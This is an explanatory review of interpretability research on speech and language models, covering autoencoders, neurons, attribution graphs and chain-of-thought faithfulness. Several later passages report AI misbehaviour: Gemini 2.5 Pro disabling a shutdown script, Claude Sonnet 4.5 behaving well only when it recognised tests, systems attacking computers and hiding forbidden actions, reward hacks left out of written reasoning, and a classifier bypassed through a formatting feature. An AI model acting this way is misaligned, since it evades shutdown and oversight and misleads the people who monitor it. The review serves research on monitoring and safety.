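A doctor who uses a speech classifier to screen for Parkinson's disease needs to know whether it responds to symptoms or to something irrelevant, such as the patient's language. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (Plantinga, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a classifier built on Whisper-small, which had an F1 score of 81.1 out of 100 on recordings of people describing a picture in French or English. The researchers had recordings from only 208 patients and 52 other people, too few to learn thousands of features, so they trained an autoencoder with 64 features and applied it once per recording. The autoencoder uses one set of weights to determine whether a feature is on and another to set its value.

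They then compared the features with 33 known properties of the speakers and recordings. One feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with spectral flux, which measures how much the sound changes from one moment to the next. People with Parkinson's often articulate less sharply, which lowers spectral flux. Another feature had a correlation of 0.82 with spectral flatness, which rises when a voice is breathy. Both features closely followed the classifier's final score. A third tracked the language of the recording but correlated only weakly with the score (−0.24), so the classifier seems to represent the language without relying on it much.

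These are correlations, and the researchers didn't switch the features off to see whether the diagnosis changed. The breathiness feature had a correlation of 0.975 with the final score, so it may mostly duplicate that score. Anything that differs between patients and healthy speakers would then correlate with it. The acoustic measures also don't account for everything the classifier does, since a classifier trained on such measures scored only 65.9.

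Researchers also look for voice features in neural audio codecs, which compress sound into short codes that many speech generators use in place of raw audio. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how four codecs represent American and British accents. They trained one accent classifier on which features were active and another on how strongly they were active, without identifying the features. In two codecs that learn partly from speech models such as HuBERT, using only which features were active lowered accuracy (F1) by 7–10 points, while using only the strengths lowered it by 19–39. In DAC, a codec designed around acoustic detail, the strengths were more informative. A list of active features, which is how people usually present an autoencoder's output, would therefore leave out much of what DAC's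 features reveal about accent.

In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues changed the features linked to age, gender and accent in five codecs and turned the result back into speech. Changing the gender features shifted a classifier's gender prediction in both directions, though the male-to-female shift was weak in two codecs. Results for age and accent were less consistent. Changing random features had smaller effects in the one codec where this was tested. The edits tended to make the speech less intelligible and lower its predicted quality, so the chosen features must encode more than the speaker's traits.

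### Why a sound feature is hard to name

A feature in a text model is often easy to name. If the 20 passages that activate it most strongly all have the word "rice" highlighted, anyone can see what they have in common, and a language model can do the same for thousands of features. But a speech feature may be active for a single frame of 20 milliseconds, which is too short to recognise by ear. Playing more of the recording helps the listener, but it also adds the words, the voice and the sound of the room. Because two clips can be alike in so many ways, inspecting examples by hand works much less well for speech than for text, as Plantinga and colleagues point out.

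Automatic captions have the same problem. Aparin and colleagues joined the frames that activated a feature into two-second clips, had a captioning model describe each clip, and had GPT-4o mini summarise the descriptions. This produced good names such as "birds chirping" and "ringing alarms". But a feature for the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had been trained mainly on music and sound effects. Joining "A" sounds from many people could also make a clip sound like a conversation.

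Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, improved the choice of clips for Qwen2-Audio by multiplying a feature's average activation in a clip by the share of the clip in which it is active. This score favours sounds that last long enough to describe. For example, if a feature reaches 10 on one token of a ten-token clip and 0 on the rest, and 1 on every token of another clip, both averages are 1, but the first clip scores 0.1 and the second scores 1. An audio-language model captions the four highest-scoring clips, and a text model names what they share.

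Experts gave these names an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names based on the model's raw activations. But the experts listened to the same clips that had produced the names, and Faisal and colleagues had kept only the 5,000 features whose clips were most alike. The rating shows that the names describe those clips well, but not whether they would predict when a feature is active in a new recording. A steering test gives some independent support. Changing features linked to happiness moved 75% of neutral recordings to the target label, compared with 13% when the researchers edited raw activations. Steering happy recordings to "angry" worked 47% of the time.

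Another solution is to label features with properties that software can measure, instead of using captions. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) did this for codecs and a music generator. Simple classifiers on the features identified pitch (66 options) with 75–87% accuracy, but timbre (20 options) with only 17–46%. This approach gives features precise names but, like a probe, finds only the properties that researchers chose to look for.

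### Are the features worth the trouble?

A probe takes much less compute to train than a sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoder should have some advantage that justifies the difference. Aparin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni and others in which autoencoder features had no advantage over linear probes on several classification tasks. They also cite *SAEBench*, which compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction error didn't always lead to better results on practical tasks. The codec study had similar results. When Wang and colleagues allowed the fewest active features, using those features to distinguish American from British accents was 3–20 points less accurate than using a simple classifier on the codec's original vectors. Allowing more features closed most of the gap, and on another accent task the features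 of one codec slightly beat the original vectors.

Features can also mislead. A small dictionary might have one feature for vehicles, while a larger one has separate features for taxis, buses and lorries. Because of this feature splitting, the number of "concepts" found depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that it should cover. If a dictionary has features for both "vehicle" and "taxi", a taxi should activate both. But training favours activating fewer features, so it may build the vehicle direction into "taxi" and leave "vehicle" off. Someone checking the "vehicle" feature would then wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the taxi as a vehicle.

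An autoencoder's reconstruction error matters too. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made the language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that the usual scores obscure this because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. In reply, Leo Gao largely agreed but wanted to also judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda accepted the general point but said that the conversion to computing power is hard to do reliably, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

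A stronger defence of autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they can reveal something unexpected. Aparin and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers trained a classifier on autoencoder features to recognise prompts about biological weapons. One feature responded to academic formatting, and the classifier treated it as a sign that the prompt was harmless. The researchers could exploit this feature to get harmful prompts past the classifier. A probe on raw activations might have learned the same bad rule, but its weights wouldn't have had readable names. Autoencoders are therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for classification, as long as someone then tests those explanations.

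### From what fires a neuron to what it adds

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In Cammarata's view, most of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses are extensions of a single theme. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

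A neuron computes an activation a, then adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's fixed vector. Most earlier research studied which inputs make the activation large. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what the neuron adds, using the J-lens to translate its output into words.

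One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both in a question about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The questions themselves have nothing obvious in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention this connection.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

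The 1% figure applies to single moments. A neuron may still add different concepts in different contexts, for example by adding −w instead of w. We can also know that a neuron added "John" without knowing what caused it to, and someone asking about the output wants to know both.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

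They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it worked on new text. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. This is a tougher test than the ratings in *AR&D* because the description has to predict what the neuron does.

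### The sceptics' answers

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the 2.9% test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 of them to understand one word. That number is what it takes to keep the model's predictions nearly intact, though, and explaining why it chose one word over another may take far fewer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing that small sets of neurons can explain particular behaviours faithfully.

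The Goodfire figure also leaves out the neurons that process every token, known as the shared expert. With them included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The router may also make neurons look selective by sending them only certain kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

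Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by testingthewaters (2026), accepts that at least some of the work should transfer to other models but notes that nobody outside the large companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. It also points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. We may learn little about those situations from a description tested on ordinary text.

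Like autoencoders, neurons can be compared with other methods on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors of harmful text without labelled examples. These detectors did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. Using the neurons' outputs as steering directions worked about as well as trained methods. Because neurons need no additional training, matching the alternatives is an advantage.

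The new approach is also harder to apply to speech. A neuron in Whisper's encoder adds a fixed vector too, but the encoder has no vocabulary for translating that vector into a word such as "John". A researcher would have to change the neuron and see how the transcript changes, or go back to describing the neuron by the sounds that activate it, which are hard to name.

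## Tracing circuits in text models, and what carries over to speech

Describing single neurons and features doesn't show how they work together to produce an output. A circuit is the set of model parts, and the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour.

A chatbot that correctly names Springfield as the capital of Illinois might identify the state and then look up its capital, or it might add up loose associations that "capital" and "Illinois" each have with Springfield. An attribution can show that "Illinois" mattered, a probe can read the state from a middle layer, and a patch at that layer can restore the right answer in an altered run, but all three results fit both accounts. Knowing the circuit would show which account is right. It would also help predict errors, because loose associations should fail more often in states where another city is much more famous than the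 capital.

### Two early circuits

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described one of the first circuits in a language model, using small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. If "Mrs Potts" appears in a text and "Mrs" comes up again later, such a model tends to predict "Potts". Two heads produce this prediction. In the first layer, one head copies the identity of each token to the next position, so the stream at "Potts" includes the information that "Mrs" came before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Mrs" uses this information to attend to "Potts" and raise its logit. An attribution would highlight the earlier name but wouldn't show that the second head depends on the first.

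In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a longer circuit in GPT-2 small, which the model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to reduce a final group's attention to "John", and the final group attends to the remaining name and copies it. The circuit's 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names.

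Both circuits consist of whole attention heads, which may have unrelated functions on other text. Smaller parts allow a more precise explanation, but a model has far too many of them to trace by hand.

### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method that builds circuits out of features and uses software to find the connections between them. For a single prompt, it produces an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others and the output. The researchers tested the method on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

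They start by training a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but an autoencoder rebuilds the activation it reads, while a transcoder reads what goes into a feed-forward network and predicts what comes out. It can therefore stand in for the network's calculation. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

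> a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))
>
> ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here x is the stream, a is the list of feature activations and ŷ is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. If several layers in a row strengthen the same property, one cross-layer feature can represent the whole sequence, which keeps the graph smaller. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

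Replacing all the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The transcoder's predictions are slightly off, and the errors can grow from layer to layer. Before tracing a prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the real and the predicted output at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the stream, at their values from the real run. This local replacement model necessarily gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the corrections make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.

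With those numbers frozen, the route from one feature to the next involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Each connection, or edge, is then easy to compute:

> edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers all the direct routes from s to t, through the stream and through the frozen attention heads, but not the routes through other features. As an invented example, suppose three earlier features feed into one that promotes "Springfield":

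| Source feature | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Illinois" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Largest city" | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The edges add up to 1.5, which is the target feature's value before the threshold. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active at 1.5. The effects of removing edges don't add up in the same way. Without the 1.2 edge from "Illinois", the total would be 0.3 and the feature would switch off, so the later layers would lose the full 1.5.

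The other nodes in the graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the candidate output tokens and the corrections, called error nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. With the default settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group features that play the same role into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, only the word's first letter matters, so the three can be treated as one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

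### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic used one of these graphs to find that Claude adds 36 and 59 along separate paths when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Features at each number represent its last digit, its exact value and its rough size. At the equals sign, some features act like entries in a lookup table. One group is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it feeds features for "the sum ends in 5". Features for rough sizes feed others for "the sum is around 92". Both paths feed a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the right answer.

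The lookup features look like a detour, but the model needs some step of this kind. Suppose a single feature had to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its value before the threshold, written v, is one term for the first number plus one term for the second plus a constant. This means that

> v(1+4) + v(2+3) = v(1+3) + v(2+4)

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both values on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5.

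To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its original value and ran the model again. Suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. Haiku answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the size of the sum and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path intact. These results support the claim that the two paths are separate. The explanation for 98 is less certain, because suppressing the features for the last digit of 59 should then have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91.

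The test also shares the graph's assumption that attention weights are fixed. During these interventions, the researchers kept the weights as they were in the original run, so they couldn't have detected an effect that works by changing where a head attends. Setting a feature to the negative of its usual value also creates a state that the model may never produce on its own, which is the problem Grant and colleagues raised about patching and steering.

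### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder's fidelity to the model is easiest to judge before anyone corrects its errors. Without corrections, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of sampled prompts. The sample included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easy cases. In a graph, error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

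Frozen attention is a bigger gap for many questions. The graph shows what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their first letter, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

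Two models can give the same output but compute it differently, so Ameisen and colleagues make the same change in the original model and the replacement and compare how they respond. They report that the interventions generally fit the graphs, with some deviations. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group of features, as the graph predicted. For the acronym, they chose the range of layers in which suppressing each group hurt the answer most, so those effects are closer to best cases than to typical ones.

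A graph also covers only one prompt. Part of the connection between two features is the same for every prompt, so one could try to read general rules from the weights. But many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to seemingly unrelated features. Adjusting the weights for how often two features are active together removed many of these connections, but the rankings then depended heavily on the co-activation statistics.

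Reading a graph also takes a lot of work. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper about Haiku, the researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come mostly from that quarter. Someone who needs to explain a particular answer can't choose a different prompt if the graph is unreadable.

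### Improvements since 2025

Anthropic's researchers have since found a way to trace attention. If a head's query and key vectors are each a sum of features, their product splits into one term for every pair:

> (q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

A large term means that this pair of features contributed to the head's attention. Goel and colleagues used such interactions in their study of questions with a harmful purpose. The number of terms grows with the product of the lengths of the two feature lists, so a full account of attention is even larger than the original graph.

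Other researchers trace neurons to avoid the transcoder's errors. *ADAG* (2026) leaves the model's forward pass unchanged and simplifies only the backward pass that computes the attributions. It automatically selects neurons whose contribution to the leading output tokens exceeds a threshold, sorts them into groups and describes each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also groups nodes automatically, but starts from finished graphs. Automatic labels save many hours, although Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable.

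In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner also report that a feature's connections to later features predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour, which is new evidence that the connections are meaningful. Researchers outside Anthropic can now build graphs for open models with a free program called circuit-tracer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used it to study whether models prepare a word before they write it. *Probe Prompting* describes the two conditions for claiming that a model does this. The model must represent the word in advance, and that representation must affect whether the word appears. A graph can suggest a candidate representation, but showing that it affects whether the word appears requires an intervention.

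### What speech research has borrowed

Speech researchers have taken over most of the tools that came before attribution graphs:

| Tool | Text models | Speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Show intermediate steps as words | Work on decoders. A speech encoder needs a decoder to turn its activations into words |
| Activation patching | Locates facts, names and tasks | Locates repetition loops, tone of voice and the layers where sound reaches text |
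| Sparse autoencoders | Used on many models, including large ones | Used on Whisper, HuBERT, codecs and audio-language models |
| Circuits | Induction heads, the name circuit and others | Single heads and layers that matter, without the connections between them |
| Attribution graphs | Published for several models | No well-known example as of December 2026 |

Someone may have traced a full circuit or an attribution graph in a speech model without the work becoming widely known. In the best-known work on Whisper, Glazer and colleagues found cross-attention layers where a patch ends a repetition loop, but they didn't trace what those layers receive or which later parts of the model use their output.

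Their results do suggest a circuit to look for. An induction head copies whatever followed the same word last time, so it is an obvious candidate for what keeps "hey hey hey" going once the decoder stops using the audio. But patching self-attention in any single layer made no measurable difference. Several layers may contain such heads, with the rest compensating when one layer is patched, or induction heads may not be the cause. One way to find out would be to patch the heads together, and then the paths between them.

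### Why speech is harder to trace

A speech encoder reads in both directions, so each position can receive information from every other. A graph is still possible because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, but it would be much larger than for text. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per token. At that rate, our seven-token sentence about the fish would have about 700 feature nodes. The same sentence fills about 125 encoder vectors in Whisper, which would give 12,500 nodes and roughly 320 times as many possible connections. Including the padding, which Whisper's encoder also processes, would raise the count to 150,000 nodes.

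Many of those nodes would be near-copies. If one feature is active throughout "rice", it appears as 15 nodes, one per vector. Supernodes already combine features at different positions, so software could probably merge nodes from neighbouring frames. It would have to keep the start and end of a sound separate, since the model may use them differently.

Cross-attention is a more basic obstacle. It is the only link between the sound and the text in Whisper, and a standard attribution graph would hold its attention pattern fixed. The graph could then show that the decoder copied something from 1.8 seconds into the recording, but not why it attended to that point. For an invented sentence or a repetition loop, that may be what the investigator wants to know. Splitting attention into pairs of features, with query features from the decoder and key features from the encoder, should help in principle,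 but it would require readable features in both the decoder and the encoder.

Readable features are the hardest part to carry over to speech. Ameisen and colleagues label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the other features it connects to. A speech encoder has no tokens to promote, and its features are hard to name by ear. That mostly leaves the connections, which are easier to interpret once some of the neighbouring features have names. If transcoders depend on their random initialization as much as the autoencoder for HuBERT's first layer did, two graphs of the same recording could also be built from different features.

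Work on images suggests that continuous input doesn't by itself prevent circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for models that answer questions about pictures. The nodes are token embeddings, features and output logits, and human experts still derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. One of its graphs explains a single feature at one layer, position and step, not a whole image. A speech researcher could set a similarly modest goal, such as explaining one encoder feature that responds to an "s" sound.

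The text half of an audio-language model is probably the best place to start. It is an ordinary language model, so existing methods should need little change. The graph could begin at the vectors from the audio side. It wouldn't explain how the encoder arrived at "lice", but it might show how the language model turned "lice" into "rice". Models that use one vocabulary for text and sound are also good candidates. Sternberg and colleagues could read hidden transcripts in the middle layers of these models, and a graph could suggest whether the spoken answer depends on those transcripts.

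### Why two leading teams changed course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on "proxy tasks". A proxy task is a test on a current model that stands in for the real goal. One example is finding a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into the model.

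Some researchers were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. Most existing methods struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and many actions in complicated environments. Extracted features still leave a substantial error, which shows no sign of going away. Backup components also make causal tests harder to interpret.

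The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now regrets measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The researchers learned more from testing practical predictions. For example, they expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. They still think autoencoders are good at revealing things nobody thought to look for.

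One of their examples comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% in the company's standard tests because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from autoencoders did no better. The team did not need to trace a circuit, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty in such work is ruling out side effects of the edit.

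Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without examining its activations. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems before shutting down, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. They added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, and the model always complied. They advise trying simple methods first, but would still use attribution graphs as a standard tool wherever a trained cross-layer transcoder is already available, since training it takes most of the resources.

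Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at levels of detail other than features and circuits.

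Lindsey puts more weight on urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of the reasoning appears in text, investigators have to look for it in the activations. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. To do that, they have to explain particular outputs, which are often long, and a graph for a single token covers very little of a long output. Anthropic now also uses methods that translate activations into ordinary sentences, which are faster to read than a graph.

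### The case for the older aim

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the DeepMind post that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially not within ten years. Nanda and colleagues replied that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But they expected too many to do so anyway, because that kind of work is more attractive, and they wanted to judge reverse-engineering by results on practical tasks as well.

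Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues against mixing the two goals: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." A tool that puts activations into words can describe thoughts that the model never had, so fluent output from a monitor doesn't mean that we understand the model. The sum 36 + 59 shows what the older approach can add, since nobody would train a probe for "a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9" without already suspecting that the model works this way.

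Cammarata makes the most optimistic case, arguing that reverse-engineering looked hopeless partly because researchers started with a badly built network. Early work on circuits relied on InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer contained almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly readable too. The smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things in one neuron.

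If the same holds for language models, researchers could trace circuits through the network's own neurons, and the transcoder's errors would no longer matter. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Readable neurons also wouldn't explain why an attention head attends to particular positions, and that part of the calculation links sound to words in Whisper.

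## Explanations in words

The easiest way to investigate why a chatbot named Chicago as the capital of Illinois is to ask it. Its explanation is quicker to read than an attribution graph, but it comes from the same model that made the mistake and may also be wrong.

Explanations in words come from three sources. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, may show how the model chose one answer over another, such as Chicago over Springfield. A model can also explain its answer afterwards if the user asks. Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first one's activations.

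### Does the written reasoning lead to the answer?

A model's chain of thought becomes part of its input as it generates text, so it can influence the answer, but the prompt can also influence the answer directly. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), written reasoning is therefore faithful only if the prompt affects the answer through that reasoning rather than directly.

Planted hints can show when a model's stated reasoning leaves out the cause of its answer. An experimenter asks the same multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "the answer is C". If the model chooses C only when the line is there, the hint caused the choice, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*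 (2026) describes a related case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given, which was visible in an attribution graph but not in the model's written reasoning.

Newer results show that the kind of hint matters. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models. When given simple hints, all of them chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than they chose that answer with no hint, though the size of the effect varied about tenfold. When using the hint took some work, the models mostly wrote that work down. The exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which followed complex hints without mentioning them at a rate 17 percentage points above its no-hint baseline. A likely reason most models wrote the work down is that a model can copy an answer such as "C" without writing any reasoning, but has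 to write out a long calculation.

The scores also depend on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic judges rated 69.7% and 82.6% of the same reasoning faithful. Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, which is one reason to be careful with low scores. *Lie to Me* also found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers, so a user who sees only the answer wouldn't learn about the hints.

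### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another test changes the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model writes "3 boxes of 8 make 24, and 24 minus 4 is 20". If the experimenter changes the first 24 to 27 and lets the model continue from there, the answer should become 23. That answer is better evidence that the model uses its written reasoning than just any wrong answer, because damaged text might confuse the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore designs each change to imply a known new answer.

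The experimenter can also cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer immediately. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used such cuts to find the point at which gpt-oss-20b had settled on its answer to a competition maths problem. Corrupting 20% of the numbers before that point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same corruption after it. The earlier text is therefore the better place to look for the reasons behind an answer, since much of the later text has little effect on it.

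These tests can make the last reasoning steps look far more important than they are. Many reasoning texts end with a line such as "The answer is 20", and models may copy that line regardless of the steps above it. When *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) removed only the closing line from worked maths problems, a model with 3 billion parameters became almost 20 times less sensitive to errors near the end.

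### Reasoning that no longer reaches the page

Training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

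In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, but it shows why a chain of thought that mentions no shortcuts can be a bad sign if the developer has trained on it.

Newer models also seem to need written reasoning less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models solve more problems without written steps if their initial training made them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents more evidence for the link with text prediction.

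The post *astra is hard to monitor* discusses the drop in monitorability that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports a broader decline from its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These findings weaken the reassuring result about complex hints, because a model has to write down only what it can't work out silently, and newer models can work out more without writing it down.

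### Asking the model afterwards

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model reads that answer and writes a likely explanation, as it could for another model's answer. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was an example. Such explanations would be more valuable if the model had privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outside reader lacks.

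Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used mistakes that models make on ordinary prompts to look for privileged access. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min), it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9, but the code returns a number from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", so the misleading names were a cause of the error.

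The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. To test for privileged access, the researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as that other model did.

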